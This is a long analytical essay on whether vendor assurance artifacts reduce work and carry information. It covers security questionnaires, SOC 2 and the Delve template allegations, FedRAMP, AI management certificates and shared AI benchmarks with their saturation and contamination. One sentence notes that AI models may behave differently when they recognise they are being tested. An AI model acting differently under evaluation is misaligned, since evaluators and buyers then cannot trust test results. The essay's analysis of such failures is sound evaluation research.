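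The number has also changed with repetition. Security Magazine credits RiskRecon and Cyentia with finding that 85% of professionals don't believe the answers, and the description of a RiskRecon-sponsored talk, *Why You Can't Trust Vendor Questionnaires* (2021), gives 81%. The 2020 survey implies at most 66%. The 81% in that survey is the share of organisations where at least three-quarters of vendors passed the questionnaire with no exceptions. *Tips to Ensure the Accuracy of Your Vendor Risk Data*, by Whistic, which sells vendor-assessment software, cites research, also done with RiskRecon, in which more than half of respondents trusted what vendors told them.

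So the exact level of trust is unknown, but the combination of high pass rates and low confidence is probably more useful to know. Most vendors passed, yet only 14% of the people surveyed in 2020 were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. The people reading the answers evidently don't take the high pass rate as a sign that most vendors are good, although it could be one. Asking more questions didn't help, since respondents with long forms were as sceptical as those with short ones.

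### Why buyers keep writing their own questions

If long forms don't increase trust, it seems odd that buyers keep adding to them. The likely reason is that the vendor does most of the extra work. Let *v* be what an answer is worth to the buyer, *r* the time it takes to read, and *a* the time the vendor needs to write it, all in minutes. The buyer gains from asking whenever

*v* > *r*,

but the two sides together gain only if

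*v* > *r* + *a*.

Suppose an answer is worth 10 minutes of the buyer's time, and takes the buyer 5 minutes to read and the vendor 30 to write. The buyer gains 5 minutes, but together they lose 25. If the buyer sends the question to 100 vendors, the buyer gains about 8 hours and the vendors lose 50. Fear of blame gives buyers another reason to ask, because after an incident everyone can see the question a buyer left out, but nobody adds up the hours vendors spent answering the others.

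Henry (2019), in an article for IBM, reports RiskRecon's estimate that each additional question costs $11.62 to $34, depending on the form's length. State of AI's *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire*, an unsigned guide for vendors, says large buyers now add 20 to 40 AI questions to their standard review. At RiskRecon's rates, 30 more questions would cost about $350 to $1,020 per questionnaire.

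Few vendors would change the price of a standard subscription because one customer sent a long form, but some refuse to answer. In *HECVAT* (2021), a thread on the EDUCAUSE Security mailing list, a university employee described many struggles with vendors that wouldn't complete the form. The employee treated refusal as a warning sign and had found that these vendors were usually new to the market or to higher education. A large vendor such as Amazon can offer its completed HECVAT and expect most universities to accept it, while a start-up that needs the sale will probably answer whatever the buyer sends.

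Bespoke questionnaires therefore count against the strict version of the claim. They have lasted for many years, although they take vendors more work than the workable alternative of sending every customer the same completed form. That alternative isn't really available when the buyer won't accept it, but allowing for this limits the claim to artifacts that both sides are free to refuse. Vendors' own reason for answering doesn't support the claim much either, because they answer mainly to win sales, not to save time. Conveyor's *2026 Customer Trust Benchmark Report*, from a company that sells answering software, quotes its 2021 finding that 80% of teams called security questionnaires critical or important to closing deals.

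#### Have shared forms replaced bespoke ones?

By 2020, only 16.5% of the organisations that RiskRecon and Cyentia surveyed used an industry questionnaire unchanged. Another 41.7% had modified one, and 41.7% said they had built their own. RiskRecon and Cyentia doubted the last figure because they suspected that many "custom" questionnaires had started as standard templates that somebody edited years earlier and everyone forgot about.

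If so, shared forms have spread mainly as a source of questions. Vendors still save some work by pasting old answers under familiar questions, but each buyer's changes reduce that saving, and vendors have to read the whole form to find the changes. The survey didn't measure how much the modified forms differed from the originals, so we don't know how much work vendors still save.

HECVAT has had mixed success. Its questions are still in use after ten years, and SaltyCloud's vendor guide, *HECVAT 4.0*, calls the 2025 revision the largest since the form began. But according to the guide, the Community Broker Index, a shared index of completed forms, closed on July 31, 2025, and universities and vendors now exchange forms directly. A vendor can still send the same document to every university, but each university has to ask for it.

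### When software writes the answers and other software reads them

Vendors began automating their replies well before the current language models. The Secure Engineer's *Questions that security questionnaires should be asking*, a practitioner's blog post, recalls that questionnaires became so repetitive in the 2010s that companies that made software for answering tenders adapted it to answer questionnaires. Newer tools draft replies from a vendor's policies and other documents. Wolfia, which sells one of these tools, also publishes model answers. Its *What is your policy on AI training using customer data?* tells vendors to state whether customer data is ever used for training and adds that "the safe default reviewers expect is that it is not". The page also tells vendors that do train on the data to describe the terms, but anyone reading it learns which answer will cause the least trouble.

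Buyers are automating as well. In ProcessUnity's survey, 44% of organisations had fully or partly adopted AI for managing vendor risk. Panorays' *Are Traditional Vendor Questionnaires Failing Cybersecurity Teams?* reports that 66% of the security chiefs it surveyed used AI-powered alternatives, though Panorays sells such tools. Universities seem to be at an earlier stage. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026) announces an August webinar on whether software could help staff review the forms.

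When both sides automate, the questionnaire finally saves work for both, so it should last if the strict claim is right. But the buyer may learn very little from it. Suppose a vendor writes a policy in January stating that it never trains on customer data. In June its engineers start using rejected chatbot replies to tune the model, and nobody updates the policy. In September the vendor's software reads the policy and writes "no" on a customer's form. The customer's software finds that the answer matches the attached policy and passes the vendor. The answer is false, even though both programs worked as intended and nobody lied.

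The answers in this arrangement add nothing to the vendor's documents, so the buyer could give those documents to its own software and skip the form. Vendors also resist bespoke questions mainly because answering them takes time. If a vendor can answer an extra question in ten seconds, it has little reason to insist on a standard form, and questionnaires may get longer.

Automation could improve assurance if buyers spent the saved time on checking. If software cut each assessment from 40 hours to 4, a buyer that assesses 20 vendors a year would save 720 hours, enough to test several of the riskiest products itself or to look at vendors it had never assessed. Software could also compare a vendor's answers with its contract, its public privacy notice and last year's form, which a tired reviewer is unlikely to do. More than half of ProcessUnity's respondents named freeing staff for higher-value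 work as the main benefit of AI. But organisations that use vendors before the necessary fixes are complete may instead approve more vendors faster.

### The answer as a promise

The Cloud Security Alliance's article calls questionnaires "somewhat of a formality" that buyers rarely evaluate. A good reply is that even an unread questionnaire leaves a written statement. If a vendor answers "no" when asked whether it trains its model on customer data, and a customer later finds its records in the model, the customer can show that the vendor said otherwise. On this view, the form is useful only when something goes wrong.

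The statement's value depends partly on the contract. Commercial contracts often say that the signed text replaces everything the parties told each other earlier, which can make it hard to sue over an answer on a separate form unless the vendor lied. Buyers seem to know this. The university employee on the EDUCAUSE list generally asked for data protection terms in the contract even when the vendor had completed a HECVAT. The GovAI Coalition published standard contract clauses alongside the FactSheet, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls both documents critical to reforming how governments buy AI. According to slides from a GovAI Coalition meeting, the clauses are meant to give agencies "more teeth".

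The answer also has to be specific enough to be proved false. A court could test the claim that "User input does not influence the model", but it would be much harder to prove that a dataset wasn't "diverse". Legal exposure and the fear that competitors will read the answers encourage vendors to be vague. One agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had been more open because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". A buyer may therefore have to choose between a statement it can enforce and a frank conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend the conversation, and advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on FactSheet answers alone.

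If a questionnaire survives because it settles who pays for a failure, it may still save some bargaining, since the parties don't have to draft a new promise for every concern. But it mainly protects the buyer, and the vendor spends hours writing answers that make it easier to sue. The blame explanation fits this case better than saved work for both sides.

Shared forms make lying easier to deter because any customer that discovers a false answer can warn the others. A vendor that gives the same false answer to 40 customers earns 40 times as much from it, but if each customer has an independent 5% chance of discovering the truth, the chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The loss needed to make lying unprofitable then falls from $2 million per customer to about $115,000. This works only if some customers check the answers and the others hear what they find. A public registry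 makes it easier to share those findings.

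## Audit reports reused across customers

A completed questionnaire contains only the vendor's own claims, however many customers receive it. For a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant is supposed to check the vendor's claims. Chio (2026) writes in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that SOC 2 has for years been the de facto signal of trust in business software. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that had helped hundreds of companies get these reports, of producing them from a template. The accusation offers a rare chance to see whether buyers stop using an assurance document once they have reason to doubt it.

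### What is in a SOC 2 report

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, introduced SOC 2 in 2011. Before then, many technology companies had been showing customers a report designed for checking financial records. The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only security is compulsory, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things examined.

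The company and the auditor write different parts.

| Part | Contents | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Scope of the work and overall opinion | Auditor |
| Management's assertion | Signed statement that the company's account is accurate | Company |
| System description | The product, the technology behind it and the security measures | Company |
| Controls and tests | Each security measure, how the auditor tested it and the result | Company lists the measures; auditor writes the tests and results |
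| Other information | Optional, such as the reason a measure failed | Company |

A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If a company's rule is to close a departing employee's accounts within a day, a Type 1 auditor would read the rule and perhaps look at one example. A Type 2 auditor might pick 15 of the 60 people who left during the period and check when each lost access.

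One report can serve many customers because most of them have the same questions about how a company protects data. The company normally sends the report under a confidentiality agreement, so few people see many reports side by side.

### How the price fell

Audits used to be slow and expensive, mainly because auditors spent a lot of time with the client's staff. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* puts the usual cost for a start-up at $20,000 to $50,000 and months of work. Companies such as Vanta then began selling software that connects to a client's cloud accounts, collects evidence automatically, supplies template policies and shows everything to the auditor on one screen.

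*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the anonymous investigation by someone whose employer was a Delve customer, describes a sales call that promised SOC 2 for about 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. The price started at $15,000 and dropped to $6,000 after the employer threatened to use a competitor. The $6,000 would also have covered certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Even if both audits had been free, that price would have paid for the penetration test at $30 an hour.

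Audits have become cheaper partly because software does some of the work better. It can read the encryption settings of 200 laptops in minutes, which gives better evidence than 200 screenshots. But it's much harder to automate the judgement about which risks matter for, say, a company that records conversations between doctors and patients. A buyer who receives the finished report can't tell whether the auditor saved time on collecting evidence or on judging risks, and usually doesn't know what the vendor paid.

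### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to found Delve, which joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and that the clients' audits were still valid.

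DeepDelver and people at other client companies then analysed the leaked files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports. They found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of the reports, and another sentence, with the same grammatical mistake each time, in 492.

All 259 Type 2 reports also had identical tests and conclusions. Each report said, in a sentence missing the same word, that the auditor couldn't test how the company handled security incidents because there had been none. Each also said that no key staff had changed roles and no customer had left. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion before the client had signed anything or described its system.

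DeepDelver alleges that auditors approved these reports without independent testing, and that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that clients can choose their own auditor. It also says that shared wording is normal because most clients of compliance software adopt a standard set of controls, and that the pre-filled documents are templates for clients to edit. In April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign".

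News outlets have confirmed some of the aftermath, but not the central allegation. The Tech reported that Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow had announced they were moving to rival platforms. According to Infinity Compliance's timeline, Delve's chief executive apologised on April 4 for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered every customer a free re-audit from a new network of auditors. Chio, who runs a vendor-risk software company, wrote in late May that the allegations were still unproven.

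Some retellings overstate the evidence. Chio's article describes 493 of the 494 reports as nearly identical, but 493 is the number of reports that share a sentence, and two honest reports could share many sentences. The 259 matching sets of test results are much harder to explain, because Delve's point about standard controls accounts for why auditors check the same things but not for why their findings match.

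The leaked reports were drafts, so the main uncertainty is whether auditors ran their own tests and replaced the template's results before signing. If they did, the drafts were careless but harmless. Any reports they signed unchanged were false. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports for the same clients would settle most of this.

### Why identical reports are nearly worthless

If the signed reports did match the drafts, a company with excellent security and a company with none would have received the same opinion. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a customer could learn little from the report except that the vendor had paid for it.

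It is possible but unlikely that the identical results were all true. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 90% chance of going through the period without a significant change in key staff, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 700 billion (0.9²⁵⁹). With a 99% chance for each company, it would still be only 7%. A reader with a single report would have had no reason for suspicion, because plenty of small companies go three months without losing a manager. Only someone with many reports could see the evidence of copying, and confidentiality made it unlikely that anyone would have them until the leak.

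A template's errors can also spread to other documents. DeepDelver's employer had a public web page listing its security measures before it had done any work on them. The company later used Delve's software to answer customers' questionnaires, and the software filled in about 70% of the answers from the template policies. Some of those answers mentioned a 200-hour penetration test that, according to DeepDelver, never took place.

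Quite a few customers ticked a box without looking at the report. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the employer lost several deals because it couldn't produce them in time. This is one anonymous company's experience, but it suggests that a buyer could get much of the missing information with one or two follow-up requests. When buyers only ticked a box, the report took almost no work on either side. If artifacts last when they keep work low for both sides, reports used this way should last.

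### What the accountants did

In February 2026, before DeepDelver's article was published, the AICPA's magazine published one warning that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of SOC work. In May, the AICPA gave new guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its audits implausibly fast or shows other warning signs, reviewers may need to take several reports, often about five, from different partners. They then compare these reports with each other and with the previous year's.

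Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients suggest that the firm didn't adapt its work to each one. The reviewer will then probably class the audits as "nonconforming", meaning they broke professional standards. The firm may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider check its finished work. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work in June.

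A reviewer needs at least two copied reports to notice the resemblance, so a sample of five is plenty if a firm copies everything but much less useful if it copies occasionally. If one report in five is a copy, a random sample of five has a 26% chance of including two or more copies. If one in ten is, the chance is 8%. If one partner does all the copying, a sample that takes each report from a different partner would include at most one copy.

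A firm could also use a language model to reword each report. Comparing the text would then not reveal the reuse, so the reviewer would have to judge whether the risk assessment suited the client. The guidance tells reviewers to look at the areas that need this kind of judgement, but doing so takes longer than spotting a repeated typo.

The AICPA has since proposed changing SOC 2. In October it released draft criteria for comment that would add points on AI, including how a company monitors its models, manages training data and guards against data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Comments close on January 15, 2027. Umesh reports that the new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after December 31, 2027, although firms could adopt them sooner. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description, according to O'Bannon (2026),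 in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*.

These changes could make an honest report more useful to AI product buyers, but they do little to prevent copying, because a template can include a paragraph on data poisoning as easily as one on passwords.

### Whether demand fell

There is no sign that demand for SOC 2 reports dropped after March 2026, as it should have if artifacts needed discriminating power to survive. The clients that left Delve went to other compliance platforms, so they evidently still wanted the reports. Fortune reported in late April that Vanta had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue. In May, the AICPA described demand as still expanding. In June, another compliance company, Scytale, sent an LED truck around New York's Tech Week to remind start-ups that their customers would ask for a SOC 2 report. Constantin (2026), in *While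 tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*, reports that missing SOC 2 reports were costing AI start-ups deals.

All of these sources benefit from demand for SOC 2 or repeat someone who does, and Vanta's revenue came mostly from sales made before the allegations. A count of tenders requiring SOC 2 before and after March would be much better evidence. Still, the whole industry would have struggled to hide a collapse in demand.

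The test is also weaker than it looks, because buyers may reasonably think that most SOC 2 reports are still sound. In the earlier example, 95% of good vendors and 40% of bad ones passed, for a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If 5% of good vendors and 5% of bad ones switched to an auditor that passes everyone, the ratio would fall only to 2.2, and buyers would have little reason to stop relying on the reports. But vendors that would otherwise fail have the most to gain from a lenient auditor. If half of the bad vendors in that group switched instead, 70% of bad vendors would pass and the ratio would be 1.4.

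Buyers can protect themselves by looking at who signed the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to check whether their auditor designed its own tests, how many clients it audits a year and whether it has business ties to the software company. Chio describes buyers asking vendors with Delve reports for independent verification before relying on those reports. If many buyers do this, SOC 2 will have survived partly because they stopped treating all reports as equal. But each buyer will have more work to do, because finding out whether an auditor is any good takes longer than reading its name.

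### FedRAMP

The US government has gone further than private buyers in trying to make one assessment work for every customer. Its FedRAMP programme, set up in 2011, assesses the security of cloud services so that federal agencies don't each have to start from scratch. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Each agency must still sign its own authorisation before it uses the service, so some work is still repeated.

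The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the 24 largest agencies had 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and about 60% more than that by April 2023. In 2019, however, 15 of the 24 told the GAO that they didn't always use the programme, although government policy required them to. As with New York's hiring audits, not everyone complied with a legal duty.

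Savings are harder to establish because nobody kept consistent records of how much work an authorisation took, even though the programme was created to avoid duplicated work. Agencies and cloud companies gave the GAO cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the government give agencies guidance on tracking the costs.

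FedRAMP also gave agencies a reason to wait for another to go first. A cloud company usually needed one agency to sponsor it, and that agency did much of the work for all the later ones. Suppose a review takes the sponsor 1,000 hours and each later agency 100. With ten agencies, the average is 190 hours, which may be worthwhile for the government as a whole, but the sponsor spends 900 hours more than any other agency.

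A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, lets companies apply without a sponsor and replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks of a system's settings. That August the programme said it would give priority to AI chat services for federal workers. Automated checks could save honest companies a lot of writing without making it easier to cheat, as long as they read the settings of the system agencies actually use. But they check only security, so an AI service could pass all of them and still give a federal employee a wrong answer about who qualifies for a benefit.

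### Certificates for AI systems

Two newer certificates deal with AI more directly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for organisations that develop or use AI. An outside body checks that the organisation has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The organisation pays for the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. Amazon's cloud business and the AI developer Anthropic have one.

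These certificates cover how an organisation manages its work but not how well its models perform. The ISO 14001 certificates that US factories held also covered management and left out results.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling a customer's refund. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents. The audit firm Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor, and describes the standard as covering security, safety and reliability. The standard seems to involve much more product testing than ISO/IEC 42001. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an unsigned reference page, cites more than 2,000 risk scenarios in the certification of UiPath, which sells office automation software.

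Scenario tests should be harder to fake than policy documents, at least while vendors don't know the scenarios. But vendors have some influence on the AIUC-1 standard. AI Era lists ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as both a certificate holder and a technical contributor.

Few companies seem to have the certificate so far. AI Era names three, including Intercom, which makes a customer service agent. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced in May that its agents had passed an audit by Schellman. By comparison, Delve alone claims more than 1,700 customers.

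The AICPA could change that. In October 2026 it announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Accounting firms can sell it to their thousands of existing SOC 2 clients.

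Combining certificates saves a vendor some work, but two still take more work than one. Sensiba, another firm that audits against AIUC-1, points out that companies with ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start because the two standards overlap on data security and governance. If each certificate takes 200 hours and a quarter of the work is common to both, a vendor needs 350 hours for the two. The vendor recovers the extra 150 hours only if buyers then drop at least that many hours of their own AI questions, and it's too early to know whether they will.

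AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which is sensible because AI changes quickly. Two vendors certified nine months apart may therefore have passed different tests, so a buyer comparing their certificates needs to check which version of the standard each one covers.

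## Shared evaluation suites for AI models

An assessor who wants to know how a model behaves has to test it or rely on somebody else's test, because a certificate for good management doesn't show this. Good tests take a lot of work to write, so most people reuse existing ones, and anyone with access can run the same suite on each new model. But developers can run it too, and a suite that once separated strong models from weak ones may eventually give nearly all of them top scores.

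### What people share

People can share three parts of a suite separately: the tasks, the software that gives the tasks to a model and records what it does, and the scoring code. In a test of whether a model can find a flaw in a computer program, the task is the faulty program plus an instruction. The software gives the model a sealed-off computer, runs its commands and stops it when time is up. The scoring code checks whether the model found the flaw. Small differences in any of these parts can change a score, as happened with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU results.

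Inspect is mainly software for running tests on AI models. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, made it free for anyone to use in May 2024. The institute's documentation, *Inspect*, describes ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding long conversations and having one model grade another. The tests come from a companion library, which Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes as having dozens of tests of coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and other subjects, built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. A tester who uses both the software and the library only has to choose a model and pay for the run. The model's developer saves less, since it gains only if testers accept one another's results.

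AILuminate lets buyers reuse test results as well as the test itself. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as suicide and self-harm, to see whether chatbots respond safely. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that there are more than 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half confidential. A group of AI models grades the replies, and MLCommons compares the number of unacceptable replies with the number from a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system gets a "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as the reference, and a "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies be unacceptable.

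MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains that AILuminate's online practice test uses about half of the full set of prompts and the same grading software as the official test, but that only official results may carry the MLCommons name. A developer can therefore practise until it expects a good grade and then ask for the official test. A buyer only has to read the grade, so AILuminate could in principle save work for both sides.

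### What a run costs

Reusing a suite saves the cost of writing it, but somebody still has to pay for each run, and the published costs vary widely. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on web programming, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers longer professional tasks. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports what the independent tester Artificial Analysis used to run its index on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models.

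The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, is the most laborious of the four suites in the table. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each result, at an average of 11.4 minutes each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the later spending limits for the agents.

| Suite | One run | Published cost |
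|---|---|---|
| Agents on Rails | 21 tasks, three times each | $75 for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 tasks | 157 hours of running time and 10.2 million output tokens (word fragments) for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Artificial Analysis index | Nine suites | $26.54 per task and 275 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | About 230 private projects | About 130 hours of human grading, plus up to $50 or $150 per project for the agent |

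At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, the Artificial Analysis run would cost about $11,000, which is trivial for a large developer but a lot for a city choosing a chatbot.

Writing a suite can take much more work than running it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 programming problems to select 500 usable ones. People who have since run those 500 tasks did not have to repeat the roughly 5,100 reviews.

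### Who uses them

Both AI developers and public institutes use shared suites. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The UK AI Security Institute uses Inspect to run many of its own tests of the most advanced models, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

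There is much less evidence about buyers. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) quotes MLCommons president Peter Mattson presenting AILuminate as a way for companies to get "better clarity" about the systems they use. But a launch statement doesn't show that any buyer dropped any of its own checks because of a grade. The FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read contained no scores from public datasets.

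One reason may be that buyers usually buy a product that combines a model with instructions, filters and the vendor's own data, rather than a model alone. MLCommons therefore grades "bare models" separately from complete systems. A hospital that reads a bare model's grade still doesn't know how the vendor's product behaves.

### Why an easy test stops separating models

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, shows how a suite loses discriminating power as models improve. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

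P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. The amount one answer reveals about the model's ability, which statisticians call its information, is

a²P(1 − P).

If a is 1.5 and the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.56. If the model's ability is three units higher, P is 0.99 and the information falls to 0.02. The tester would need about 23 times as many questions to measure the stronger model with the same precision.

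Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 3.5. On 100 questions of difficulty 0, they would average 98.9 and 99.5 correct answers, so a single lucky answer could reverse their order. On 100 questions of difficulty 3, they would average 50 and 68, which makes the same difference in ability much easier to detect.

The easy test can still identify a weak model, since one with an ability of 0 would get about 50 of the easy questions right. This is why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, describes a saturated test as potentially useful for coarse filtering but unreliable for ranking. The formula is also symmetrical, so a test that is far too hard gives as little information as one that is far too easy.

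### How many suites have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the expected random error in the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are much closer together than this error. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or above as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

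The "nearly half" figure is less solid than it appears because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test with 10,000 questions, an ordinary calculation would treat the gap as clearly real, and the index would be almost zero. With the square root, the index is 0.78, so the test counts as highly saturated. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, so it is more reliable than the "nearly half" figure.

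The index also doesn't show whether models have mastered a test or are stuck on it. On Agents' Last Exam, the top five agents pass between 41.8 and 45.9% of 122 tasks. The index for these scores would be about 0.96, although even the best agent fails more than half of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Better agents could spread the scores out again.

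Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the saturation formula depends on the error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. Tests that experts put together held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Open-ended questions didn't last noticeably longer than multiple-choice ones.

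When models tie on accuracy, evaluators can still compare them in other ways. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 92% of runs, so the newer model's advantage was in price and other measures.

### Answers in the training data

A model can also get a high score because it has seen the answers. In item response terms, those questions have become easier for that model alone, and the tester mistakes its higher score for ability.

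SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in public software projects, and a model solves a task if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version of the suite in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to get details of the task out of three other models. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original repair exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of a task from its ID. All three had evidently seen at least some of the material in training, which isn't surprising since the projects and their repairs are public.

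Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model hadn't solved consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. A program could pass one task only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions.

That share comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on a public leaderboard in June 2026. That score leaves only 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the flawed tasks. An obvious explanation is that it had memorized the published repairs, although a strong model may also have worked out some of the missing details from nearby code.

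OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down a leaderboard that its rival Anthropic came to dominate. But OpenAI found the same contamination in its own model, and its examples are specific enough for others to check.

### Picking the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous replies they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

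To see how much a developer could gain by entering several models and hiding the lower scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies was due to chance. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with the same margin of error and published only the best score, that score would be about 20 points too high on average.

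Real versions differ in quality as well as luck, so choosing the best one can also improve the product. Singh and colleagues' simulation is less helpful for estimating the gain in score, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives. They mainly recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, which would take almost no extra work.

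Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even complete and honestly reported scores may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

### The Remote Labor Index over thirteen months

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a hard test can become informative and then start to lose its usefulness. Its 240 projects include product design, architecture, data analysis and video, and a typical one took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

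The last column of the table applies P(1 − P) to the best score, as a share of the maximum, and assumes for simplicity that all projects are equally hard.

| Date | Best agent | Success rate | Information per project, share of maximum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 10% |
| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 16% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 53% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 97% |

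At first the test was too hard to separate models well. The best agent completed about six projects and the worst about two. So Mazeika and colleagues also had judges pick the better of two agents' attempts, which let them rank agents that failed nearly every project.

By November 2026 the test was close to its most informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That 20-point gap is far larger than chance would explain on this many projects. But the test can't rank the other two models, because only a gap of about 7 points or more would be clear.

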